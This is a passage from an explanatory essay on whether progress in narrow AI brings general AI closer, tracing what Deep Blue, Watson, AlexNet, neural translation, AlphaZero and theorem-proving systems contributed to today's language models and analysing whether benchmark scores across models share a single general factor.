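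If Javed is right, none of the language models' weights will end up in an AGI, even though the models have mastered a quarter of intelligence. Researchers would keep only what they have learned about methods, such as the fact that neural networks can handle language, which surprised even Sutton. This is still far from the independence view, because Sutton thinks the general methods are right and the industry is applying them to the wrong source of data. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026) reports him saying that his own design can't be built yet and that AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

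Others have made similar bets. Fortune (2026) reported that Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had left to start a company and was interested in new methods for continuous learning. Patel and Sutton both expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but they disagree about whether a language model is a good starting point. They can't settle this by appealing to the Bitter Lesson, because each can describe his preferred approach as the one that scales.

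### General ability as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes general ability as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. One of these services is developing new services. Everyone discussed so far has assumed instead that AGI would be a single system.

Suppose someone needs a job done that no existing service can do. AI development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test a system, then upgrade it based on user feedback. The collection of services could eventually learn and do everything that people can, even if no single system in it could. The list of services would keep growing and each new one would take less time to add, without any single moment when narrow AI became general.

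Drexler reasoned that AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI gradually automates human tasks, it will gradually automate AI research too. In 2019 he pointed to programs that already chose the settings for a training run or searched for better network designs. These programs are as narrow as a chess program, but improving them can speed up the development of many other AI services, so progress on them matters more than progress on chess.

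A defender of the independence view can reject the first step of this argument, where Drexler assumes "by hypothesis" that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks. He also expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Chollet's question about efficiency also applies to the development service, which may need many examples before it can deliver something new. If it needs a million, the collection of services will be no help with a new disease, for which few examples exist.

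A single language model now does several jobs that Drexler treated as separate services, but such models also call on narrow tools. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent version of o3 that plays chess far better than any person by downloading and running a chess program, although language models themselves are "at best mediocre" at the game. The old, narrow program would directly extend what the general system can do, without improving its ability to learn.

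### A ladder with an unknown number of rungs

Narayanan and Kapoor have their own ladder of generality, based on how much work it takes to get a computer to perform a new task. Early special-purpose machines needed new hardware. Programmable computers needed only new instructions, and machine learning let engineers supply examples instead. With a pretrained model, a few examples are often enough, and a model trained to follow instructions may need only a request in ordinary language.

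Alexander's ladder has a top, but Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody knows how many rungs remain on theirs. They expect long periods on one rung and sudden moves to the next. In their view, researchers have always been very bad at predicting how far the current rung would take them and when the next would appear. They name learning on the fly as one ability that is still missing. A system with o3's design can't acquire a new skill from experience unless its developers update its training, and overcoming this limit is an open research problem.

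They also deny that any particular level of ability marks the arrival of AGI. Nobody who sees a nuclear explosion doubts that the bomb works, but when o3 came out, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only marginal improvements.

This ladder supports continuity about methods, because the builders of each rung used the earlier ones. Pretrained models run on programmable computers and learn by gradient descent, which people had already used to train networks for single tasks. But the ladder is of little use for forecasting, because the six completed rungs could be six of seven or six of twenty. Much narrow work also improves the current rung without helping anyone reach the next. The expert systems of the 1980s got better as specialists added rules, but the networks that later learned from examples did not incorporate those rules.

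Some people still think there is a sharp line between narrow and general AI. Readers discussing the online essay *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* compared general intelligence to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any possible computation given enough time and memory. A machine either has this property or lacks it. But one reader pointed out that the threshold is extremely low. Rule 110 meets it, though it is only a row of black and white cells that change according to their own color and the colors of their two neighbors. There is also no higher threshold. If general intelligence works like this, AI may cross the line early and still have a long way to go, because a Turing-complete system can be impractical for ordinary tasks such as accounting.

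### Nine parts of ten

Another argument from online debates about AGI allows that present AI may lack something essential. If a technology needs ten components, and over several decades people have worked out how to build nine but made no progress on the tenth, it would be odd to say that the technology is as far away as ever. Similarly, even if present AI entirely lacks creativity or abduction, AI research may still have brought AGI closer. This is a good answer to Deutsch's "no progress whatever" and Larson's "not one step closer".

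Finishing nine of ten components doesn't show that AGI is close, however, because the tenth may be much bigger than the others. Suppose each of the nine finished components took one unit of work. If the tenth also takes one, the project is 90 percent complete. If it takes nine, the project is half complete, and if it takes 81, only 10 percent complete. The tenth component might also turn out to be several components.

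If strong AI needs ten components, finishing nine of them may not make it arrive sooner. When different people work on the components at the same time, the slowest component determines the arrival date. If the tenth can't be ready before 2060, the date is the same whether the others are finished in 2026 or 2050. Progress on the others matters to a forecast only if it makes the tenth easier to find, or frees people and money to look for it.

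There is some reason to think that progress in narrow AI makes AGI easier to build. Before deep learning, researchers might have needed a complete theory of intelligence to build an AGI. Now a modest change to an existing network, tried on a hunch, might be enough, because gradient descent fills in details that nobody knows how to specify. Cognitive synergy is a reason for doubt, since parts that work well alone may need rebuilding before they work together.

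Finishing nine parts may also have a less than proportional practical effect. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of research that consists of summarizing papers and moving fluids into test tubes. If the two steps take equal time and depend on each other, software that does all the summarizing instantly can at most double the speed of the research.

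AI researchers have no agreed list of the parts AGI needs, so anyone who says that nine out of ten are finished is guessing at both numbers. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six missing parts: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Its claim that language models have made no progress on any of them is too strong, because a pretrained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples, which earlier networks generally could not. But someone who accepts the list will think AGI is much further away than someone who believes only one part is missing.

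## What did famous narrow systems contribute to today's general models?

The general models of 2026 are large language models that reason in writing and use tools. Whether or not they count as AGI, they are the broadest AI systems anyone has built. Engineers know a good deal about their parts and where those parts came from, so we can check how many began in narrow systems. The six best-known lines of narrow work are chess, a television quiz, image recognition, translation, Go and mathematics.

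### Deep Blue, and tasks that seemed to need general intelligence

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only to play chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent and as moody as a person, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. After Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalled the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He remembered finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979.

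According to Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master "thinking" to play chess, because the only chess players anyone knew of were people, who are general intelligences. If that assumption had been right, a champion chess program would have been close to proof of AGI.

Deep Blue combined a general-purpose supercomputer with hundreds of chips that IBM designed only for chess. The supercomputer worked out the first few moves of each line of play and handed the rest to the chips, which searched further and scored the positions they reached. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, told Scientific American in *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the 1997 version examined 100 to 200 million positions a second and could look six to eight moves ahead for each side. Machine learning for game programs was then too primitive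 to help much, so grandmasters chose opening moves for the engineers to program in and played practice games to expose weaknesses, which the team fixed one by one where the chips allowed it. The result was so narrow that, as Davis pointed out, Deep Blue couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" or tell whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter responded, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In these remarks, which The Spokesman-Review printed in 1996, he added that one can also fly without flapping wings. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is as odd as denying that an airplane flies. He also admitted that after the 1996 match he had told his students it would be many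 years before a computer could challenge the best players.

Today's general models contain almost nothing from Deep Blue. Nobody reused its chess chips, opening moves or scoring rules. *IBM Marks 15 Years Since Deep Blue Defeated Garry Kasparov* (Socrates, 2012) reports that IBM used the technology for other work, including drug development and risk analysis, but any fast computer could do that work. In a passage on Chess Programming Wiki, Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote a champion checkers program, had complained that most work on computer chess was engineering rather than science, and predicted that its conventional methods would "yield little of further interest to the AI community".

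Second Thoughts concludes from chess that people find out why a task didn't need general intelligence only by building a machine that does it. It later gives the example of the Advanced Placement biology exam, which GPT-4 passed with what the post calls shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. The conclusion is sound for Deep Blue, because the engineers knew how it worked and could see that it had no broader ability. It is weaker for a language model, because nobody can read its reasoning from its weights in the same way. Someone who treats every success as proof that the task was easier than it looked, without checking how the machine did it, can never count a success as evidence of progress.

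### Watson

Deep Blue's most direct legacy was IBM's attempt to win at *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz with wordy, often punning clues on almost any subject. IBM wanted a challenge that would attract as much interest as Deep Blue had and be closer to its business. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that an existing question-answering system, which four people at IBM had developed over six years, answered 13 percent of a sample of clues correctly. The Watson team spent months implementing methods from the research literature, with little effect, and then rebuilt nearly everything.

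Watson first searched a large stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books for possible answers to a clue, and usually found several hundred. Quick tests cut these to about a hundred. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence for each remaining answer, and a formula fitted by machine learning combined the ratings into a confidence level. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough.

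IBM's Watson played *Jeopardy!* by combining many imperfect judgments about possible answers. One clue read, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and one of the stored sentences was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counts the words shared by the clue and the sentence scores Ford and Nixon about equally, while one that works out who did what to whom scores Nixon higher. In February 2011, Watson won $77,147 against the show's two most successful champions, who won $24,000 and $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*.

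Ferrucci and colleagues, who built IBM's Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, set out to make reusable technology, unlike the Deep Blue team. They had little choice, because 20,000 clues had about 2,500 different types of answer, and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Looking up answers in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues. They also tested the same design on an older question-answering competition and had begun adapting it to medicine. In a promotional video quoted in Andrew Ng's *AGI Progress Report*, IBM promised a system for "all sorts of applications in the world".

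The New York Times' *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021) reported that Watson had not remade any industry, and that IBM's share price had fallen by more than 10 percent since Watson played *Jeopardy!*. IBM's own history is much more positive, but IBM had put the Watson name on many products, and the successes listed include weather forecasts and satellite image analysis, which have little to do with the machine that played the quiz. According to Fortune's *IBM brings back Watson AI* (2023), the company relaunched the brand that year as watsonx, this time using "foundation models", large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many purposes.

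General models replaced Watson's technology instead of building on it. *What Language Models Know* puts the cost of Watson at around $1 billion and notes that later language models could do similar tasks "right off the shelf". Like Watson, many current models search for documents before answering, and some produce several answers and pick the best. But the researchers who added these abilities came from work on neural networks and didn't use Watson's scoring programs.

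Watson's design was general in theory, but each new use took a lot of work, because people had to study sample questions, collect suitable documents and tune the scoring. Applying it to cancer treatment was more like starting a new project than teaching an existing system a new subject.

### AlexNet

AlexNet's task was narrower than Watson's. It had to choose among 1,000 labels for each photograph, and about 120 of those labels were dog breeds. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet in 2012 with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. The neural network had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs. In that year's competition, its top five guesses missed the right label 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the best rival entry.

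*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) describes AlexNet as a combination of three things that had each been a niche interest. The first was *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights. Hinton and two colleagues published it in 1986, after others had found versions of it, but neural networks still could not consistently beat other kinds of machine learning. The second was ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford started in 2006, against conventional wisdom, with the aim of covering every noun in English. The third was the computing power of graphics chips (GPUs), which Nvidia had developed to draw three-dimensional scenes. Krizhevsky trained the network on two of them in his bedroom at his parents' house.

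Developers of language models reused the whole recipe of a deep network, backpropagation, a very large collection of data and GPUs. They also reused improvements that researchers made while competing on ImageNet. By 2015, networks with many layers had a puzzling problem. Adding more layers could make them worse even on the photographs they had trained on. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft solved it by having each group of layers add a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

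output = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F(x) is the correction that the layers compute. If a group of layers can't improve the result, training can push F(x) toward zero, and the input passes through unchanged. He's team won that year's competition with a 152-layer network. Today's language models use the same addition, called a residual connection, throughout their networks.

Language models use little of what was specific to photographs in AlexNet. They do not use its weights or its list of labels, and their pretraining does not require people to label anything.

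Veteran computer vision researchers weren't convinced when Krizhevsky's team presented AlexNet in 2012, though LeCun, who was in the room, called it a turning point for AI. A Swiss network trained on GPUs had won four smaller image contests the year before. Without AlexNet, someone else would probably have shown the same result within a year or two, so its contribution was to make that happen sooner. Hsu mentions that the Toronto students' first successes with GPUs were in speech recognition, which already suggested that the method wasn't specific to images.

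### Machine translation

Translation was Bar-Hillel's original example of a misleading first step, yet it later gave general models their basic design.

Statistical translation was already under way when Nirenburg surveyed the field in the mid-1990s. Programs compared many texts with their human translations and calculated which words and phrases tended to correspond. He thought the most remarkable feature of these techniques was that they were "not at all specific to their subject matter", since biologists used the same ones to study the human genome. He still expected them to fail eventually, because he thought language was too open-ended.

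By 2014, researchers were replacing these calculations with neural networks. One network, the encoder, turned the sentence into a fixed quantity of numbers, and a second, the decoder, produced the translation from them. A fifty-word sentence had to fit into as many numbers as a five-word one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this was a bottleneck. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), they let the decoder draw on the whole source sentence and learn which words mattered for each word it produced. This mechanism is called *attention*.

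Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" shows how attention helps with translation. To translate "pen" correctly, a network needs information from "box". Suppose it gives "pen" a relevance score of 2, "box" a score of 1 and "was" a score of 0, ignoring the other words. A standard formula called softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total. The three words get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then averages the information from the words in those proportions, so what it passes on about "pen" includes information from "box". Gradient descent finds network parameters that produce useful scores, so nobody has to program the scores by hand.

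Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed most of what had surrounded attention in earlier translation networks. Those networks had usually read a sentence one word after another. In the new design, the *transformer*, every word produces a query (roughly, what it is looking for), a key (what it offers) and a value (the information it passes on), each of which is a list of numbers. In matrix form, with Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key, the calculation is

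Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The products of queries and keys are the relevance scores. Dividing them by √d keeps them from becoming so large that one word gets almost all the weight. During training, a GPU can run these calculations for all the words at once, so the design suits the hardware that made AlexNet possible.

The Google team tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, it scored 28.4 for German, more than two points above the best earlier systems. It reached 41.8 for French after three and a half days on eight GPUs, a small fraction of the computation needed to train the best earlier models. It also did well on the one other task the team tried, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences.

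In 2018 OpenAI dropped the transformer's encoder and trained the decoder alone to predict the next word in about 7,000 books. This training didn't need the paired sentences in two languages that translation systems had learned from. OpenAI called the result GPT, and the T stands for "transformer". It also reused a technique for handling rare words from translation research. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh had adapted a data compression method to split such words into common pieces, so that a network could process words it had never seen.

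Bar-Hillel was right about the translation programs he knew, but wrong to extend his warning to machine translation as a whole. The transformer contains none of the dictionaries or grammar rules of the 1950s, and nothing from Eurotra, a large European translation project that Nirenburg says never built a realistic system. But it was developed about sixty years after his warning by people working on translation, using a method he had dismissed.

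It may matter that the task was translation. A machine can play superb chess without being able to do anything else, but a good translator has to handle word order, references to things several sentences back, and nearly any subject. A method that does this well is more likely to be useful elsewhere. Training data was also plentiful, because governments and companies had produced millions of pages with human translations.

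### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned without the program for the game's rules that its predecessor AlphaZero had used. One of its networks turned a board position or screen image into an internal summary, and another predicted the next summary, the reward and the chance of winning if MuZero made a given move. It searched through these predictions instead of real positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

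In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available *reasoning model*, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said that it used reinforcement learning but gave few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own procedure in January 2025. It took a pretrained language model, gave it problems with known answers and had it try each one several times. Training then made the words in better-than-average attempts more likely. The adjustment depends on

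A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward for one attempt and the mean and standard deviation are for all attempts at the same problem. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for a correct attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. On a hard American mathematics contest, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 16 to 71 percent.

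DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Like AlphaZero, it learned from whether the final result was good, without human examples of the intermediate steps. But R1-Zero started from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, while AlphaZero started from random weights. R1-Zero also had no opponent and didn't use AlphaZero's kind of search. DeepSeek tried such a search and gave up, because there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a game, and it was hard to train a network to judge an unfinished solution.

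DeepSeek's formula is a variant of PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used PPO to train a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2, and then to make language models give answers that people rated highly. PPO belongs to a family of methods from the early 1990s. AlphaGo's makers used another method from that family, but in only one stage of its training. Reasoning models therefore owe more to the earlier methods they share with AlphaGo than to AlphaGo itself.

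Ideas and people also moved from games to language. Noam Brown built programs that beat professional poker players, and found that letting such a program think for about 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times bigger. When he joined OpenAI in 2023, he said he wanted to make the methods from games "truly general". Reasoning models don't contain a poker program, but they rely on the same finding that extra time to think can help more than extra size.

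### From AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

AlphaZero's most direct successor in mathematics was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check them. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. It was rewarded for proofs that Lean accepted, as AlphaZero was for winning games. DeepMind's separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry, used a language model to suggest extra points and lines to draw and a hand-built program to deduce the consequences.

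At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high school students, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. But people translated the problems into formal language for them by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each.

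A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores with general language models. Each model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, working in ordinary English and within the time limit. OpenAI's model had no internet access and used no proof software. DeepMind said it had given its model a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general hints about Olympiad problems. So the models had trained on a great deal of mathematics, but they no longer needed hand translation, a geometry program or formal proofs.

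The research results of 2026 again used proof software. Without Lean, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been nearly worthless, because no person could have checked it. But Claude, which found the proof, is a general model. Alpöge, an expert, guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem used a different kind of scaffolding. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Running that many agents takes a lot of software, but little of it has to be specific to mathematics.

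Lean itself is a large system built by hand. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013, mainly to check proofs and software, and volunteers have spent years writing a library of definitions and theorems for it. General models now use this narrow tool much as a mathematician does. They can also train with it, because it gives a reliable reward for a correct proof. AlphaProof showed early on how well this works. DeepMind and its rivals have published too little about their recent training for outsiders to tell how much they took from AlphaProof and how much they would have done anyway.

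These results have also made part of Second Thoughts' argument out of date. The post, written in the days of GPT-4, compared language models' successes to those of a tennis player who wins Wimbledon and the other major tournaments, which is impressive but gives no reason to expect a win in the Tour de France. It argued that a qualified person could do all the tasks the models had succeeded at in a few minutes, without background information or revision. That does not describe research on the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison can still be made between subjects, since mathematics is only one of them, but language models can clearly do a wider range of tasks than the post predicted.

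### What carried over

| Line of work | Reused in general models | Not reused | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Almost nothing | Chess chips, opening moves, scoring rules | Very little |
| Watson | At most, a similar way of searching for and ranking answers | More than 50 scoring programs, its stored collection | Very little |
| AlexNet | Deep networks trained on GPUs with large data sets; later, residual connections | Labels and weights | A great deal |
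| Neural translation | Attention, the transformer, splitting words into pieces | Encoder (in GPT), paired sentences | The most |
| AlphaGo to MuZero | Learning from final results; the value of extra thinking time | Self-play, tree search, game networks | Some |
| Mathematics | Lean as a checker and a source of rewards | Geometry program, hand translation of problems | Tools more than systems |

The table supports the claim that people working on narrow tasks produced parts and methods that general models now depend on. The transformer alone would be enough to support it. A defender of the independence view can accept this and still deny that the transformer brought AGI closer, by arguing that language models are not on the way to AGI. That argument has to rest on what language models lack, since they came largely from narrow work.

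### The selection problem

The table is a bad guide to how often narrow work contributes to general models. AlexNet and the transformer are famous because general models grew out of them. If five of 200 narrow projects later supply an important part of a general model, a historian working backward from the finished model will find those five and may conclude that narrow projects usually contribute. Someone choosing a project at random from the 200 at the start has a 2.5 percent chance of picking one of the five.

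Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo became famous in a different way, through public contests, before anyone could know what their methods would lead to. The record of these three alone is much worse. Deep Blue and Watson contributed very little to today's general models, and AlphaGo contributed something. The original transformer contributed most, but it had no public contest, and few people outside the field heard of it in 2017. Three contests are too few to calculate a rate, but they are a reason not to use publicity to measure a system's importance for AGI.

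Experts could not reliably predict which work would be most influential either. In his 1996 review, Davis compared two works by the AI researcher Eugene Charniak: a bold but vague 1974 thesis on how a machine might understand children's stories, and a careful 1993 book on finding statistical patterns in large collections of text. Davis called the book valuable but "intellectually quite conservative", and was "still romantic enough" to believe that the thesis would have more influence in the long run. He was wrong, since large language models work by finding statistical patterns in enormous collections of text.

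Nirenburg expected researchers to swing back toward explicit models of meaning. He also wrote that regular competitions between systems favor approaches that improve steadily over those that take a long time to mature. His point helps to explain why such mistakes are common. Neural networks took 26 years to get from backpropagation to AlexNet, and an observer in 2000 could reasonably have listed them among the ideas that had been tried and had disappointed.

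IBM did more than almost anyone to develop statistical translation in the early 1990s, but it became famous for Deep Blue and Watson instead. Nirenburg called the translation group's results "rather modest", but of the three projects, its work was the closest to the line of research that led to language models.

Some people did guess right. Sutskever believed before AlexNet that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and Vaswani and colleagues planned to try the transformer on images, audio and video. We quote them today because they were right, but many others were just as confident about expert systems or hand-built stores of common sense. A fair test of foresight would count those predictions too.

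### Did general methods carry over better than task-specific engineering?

On the whole, famous narrow systems did contribute to today's general models. Developers mostly kept the ways of learning, as the Bitter Lesson would predict, and mostly discarded knowledge about one task, such as the value of a safe king in chess or the rules of geometry.

There are exceptions in both directions. Lean is a system of formal rules built by hand, with no training. GPUs were designed for computer graphics, and their use in AI owes a lot to luck, because drawing a scene and training a network both require enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. AlphaZero's combination of self-play and search is a general learning method, but most of it has not yet carried over to language models.

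It would also be circular to call a method "general" because people later reused it. A fairer test is whether the method, at the time of its success, already worked on a different kind of task without much extra human effort. Deep Blue's method would have failed this test in 1997. The networks behind AlexNet would have passed in 2012 because they had already succeeded with speech. The transformer passed in 2017, but only narrowly, since its second task also concerned sentences. Watson's makers thought it passed, but both of its tests consisted of questions with short factual answers, and each new field needed months of work by specialists. AlphaZero is harder to classify because it moved easily from Go to chess, but both are games with exact rules, two players and a clear winner, features that text lacks.

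The test therefore gives the right answer for Deep Blue, AlexNet and the transformer, and for Watson if one applies it strictly. But applying it strictly is easy in hindsight, when we know which differences between tasks mattered. In 2012 a forecaster could have used the test to conclude that deep networks were worth watching, but not to predict that the next major contribution would come from machine translation.

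## Do abilities in current models grow together?

The attention mechanism carried over from translation to general models. Abilities can carry over too, if a model that learns more mathematics also gets better at law or planning without being trained on them. Success at one task is then also progress on others. Otherwise, developers have to train each ability separately, and even many successes may not improve the remaining abilities.

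In comparisons of many models, those that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others. But when researchers train one model on one kind of task, its performance on other kinds improves much less consistently.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He explained this with a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says it usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores.

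A small example shows where such a percentage comes from. Suppose many models take 12 tests. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 12. They then look for the weighted combination of tests that captures as much of this total as possible. The amount it captures is called its eigenvalue. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the best combination weights all n tests equally, and its eigenvalue is

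λ = 1 + (n − 1) × r

If 12 tests all correlate with one another at 0.775, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 11 × 0.775 = 9.5, or 79 percent of the total variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 1, or 8 percent. This calculation is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar but first sets aside the variation specific to each test.

Zhu (2026) got almost exactly this result from real models in *One Capability or Many?*. The data came from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026, which listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all 12 tests in the study. Eight tests covered areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The other four were "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as operating a computer through typed commands. The largest component accounted for 79.4 percent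 of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, and in random data of the same size it would rarely have exceeded 1.79. The second component was no larger than chance would produce.

Zhu examined whether economic benchmarks measure anything that academic ones miss. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. A model's average on the other 11 tests predicted 77 percent of the variation on an economic test. Using three dimensions instead of one average raised this to 81 percent, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. The 11 tests included the other economic benchmarks, so Zhu did not show that academic tests alone can predict performance on paid work.

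*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Its scores came from the same leaderboard company as Zhu's, so the two results are not independent. Ilić and Gignac (2024) had earlier studied a much larger group of models and found a factor that explained somewhat less of the variance.

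| Study | Models with complete scores | Tests | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The researchers used different tests and slightly different calculations, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But all four are larger than the usual figure for people.

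### Why scores rise together

Abilities in AI models can improve together without one causing another to improve. Newer models usually have more training data, more computation and better methods, all of which can improve many abilities at once. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Model size accounts for part of the correlation between abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 19 language and reasoning tasks on a leaderboard of open models, whose sizes are public. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what could be predicted from the number of weights in each model. Even among models of the same size, those that did better on one task still tended to do better on others.

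Leading companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date alone could account for about half of the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty was large enough that the data were compatible with no drop at all. Krakauer made a similar adjustment to his 19 models, and the share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Both adjustments also remove real progress, because later models are better partly for reasons that a believer in general ability would count as gains in that ability.

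A common cause can produce a strong general factor even when no ability helps any other. Suppose that developers train 12 skills separately, with no transfer between them, and that companies with bigger budgets spend more on every skill. Each score is then the effect of the budget plus luck. If the budget contributes about 3.4 times as much variance as luck, every pair of tests correlates at 0.775, and the largest component again accounts for 79 percent of the variance. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related objection to Spearman in 1916, arguing that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

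Developers also train their models for the benchmarks their customers look at. A company that prepares its model for all the well-known tests will raise all those scores together. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" because their tests mostly measured what models had already learned.

The tests also resemble one another. Most are written questions with answers that a computer can check. Zhu left out the one test that used images because too few models had taken it. Haznitrama and colleagues regard their own figure of 75 percent as a sign that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. A general factor found in these tests may reflect skill at answering written questions, which is broad but covers less than the full range of human abilities.

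Even the number of factors depends on the method. Kearns at first found one factor with 72 percent of the shared variance. When he allowed for scores flattening near the top and bottom of a test, that factor split into three, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. Zhu cites other researchers who found three factors in one collection of benchmarks and eight in another. We can be confident that today's scores are strongly correlated, but not that a single ability explains the correlation.

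### Has the general factor peaked?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor in AI has already risen and fallen. He divided the models into four periods by release date and repeated the analysis for each period, using four tests covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the largest component |
|---|---|---|
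| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that companies at first all trained ever larger networks on ever more text, so their models differed mainly in how far they had taken this approach. Later, some companies built models that reason at length before answering, while others specialized in code or relied more on outside tools. A model could then be ahead in competition mathematics without being equally far ahead in general knowledge. When he added a fifth test, of graduate-level science, the share fell from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third. He regards this as the best evidence for a fall, because when models are released within a few months of each other, their release dates alone can't explain correlations between their scores.

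The groups are very small. The rise depends on three early models, and with only three models the largest component must account for at least half of the variance, whatever their scores. Krakauer acknowledges that the last group, with four models and four tests, is too small for a significance test. In the periods he could test, he found no reliable sign of a second dimension. When he added models one at a time without dropping the old ones, the largest component's share of the variance in the four-test set stayed above 90 percent.

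The fall from 92 to 77 percent could also have happened without any specialization. By the third period, average scores had risen from 59 to 80 percent, which left less room for models to differ. Suppose overall ability contributes ten times as much variance to each test as luck does. The tests then correlate at 10/11, or 0.91, and with five tests the general factor accounts for 93 percent of the variance. If the spread in the models' overall ability halves, the variance due to ability falls to a quarter, while the variance due to luck stays the same. The correlation then drops to 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, and the general factor's share to 77 percent, even though the models have only become closer in overall ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shrinking gap between top models as one of the clear patterns of 2025.

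Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between tests were then negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another. But the calculation itself produces negative correlations. If we subtract a pupil's average mark from five individual marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so a high remainder in one subject has to be balanced by low ones in others. His five tests carry nearly equal weight, so the average correlation has to be close to −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science, and schoolroom arithmetic with coding, so there may well be some structure beneath the general factor.

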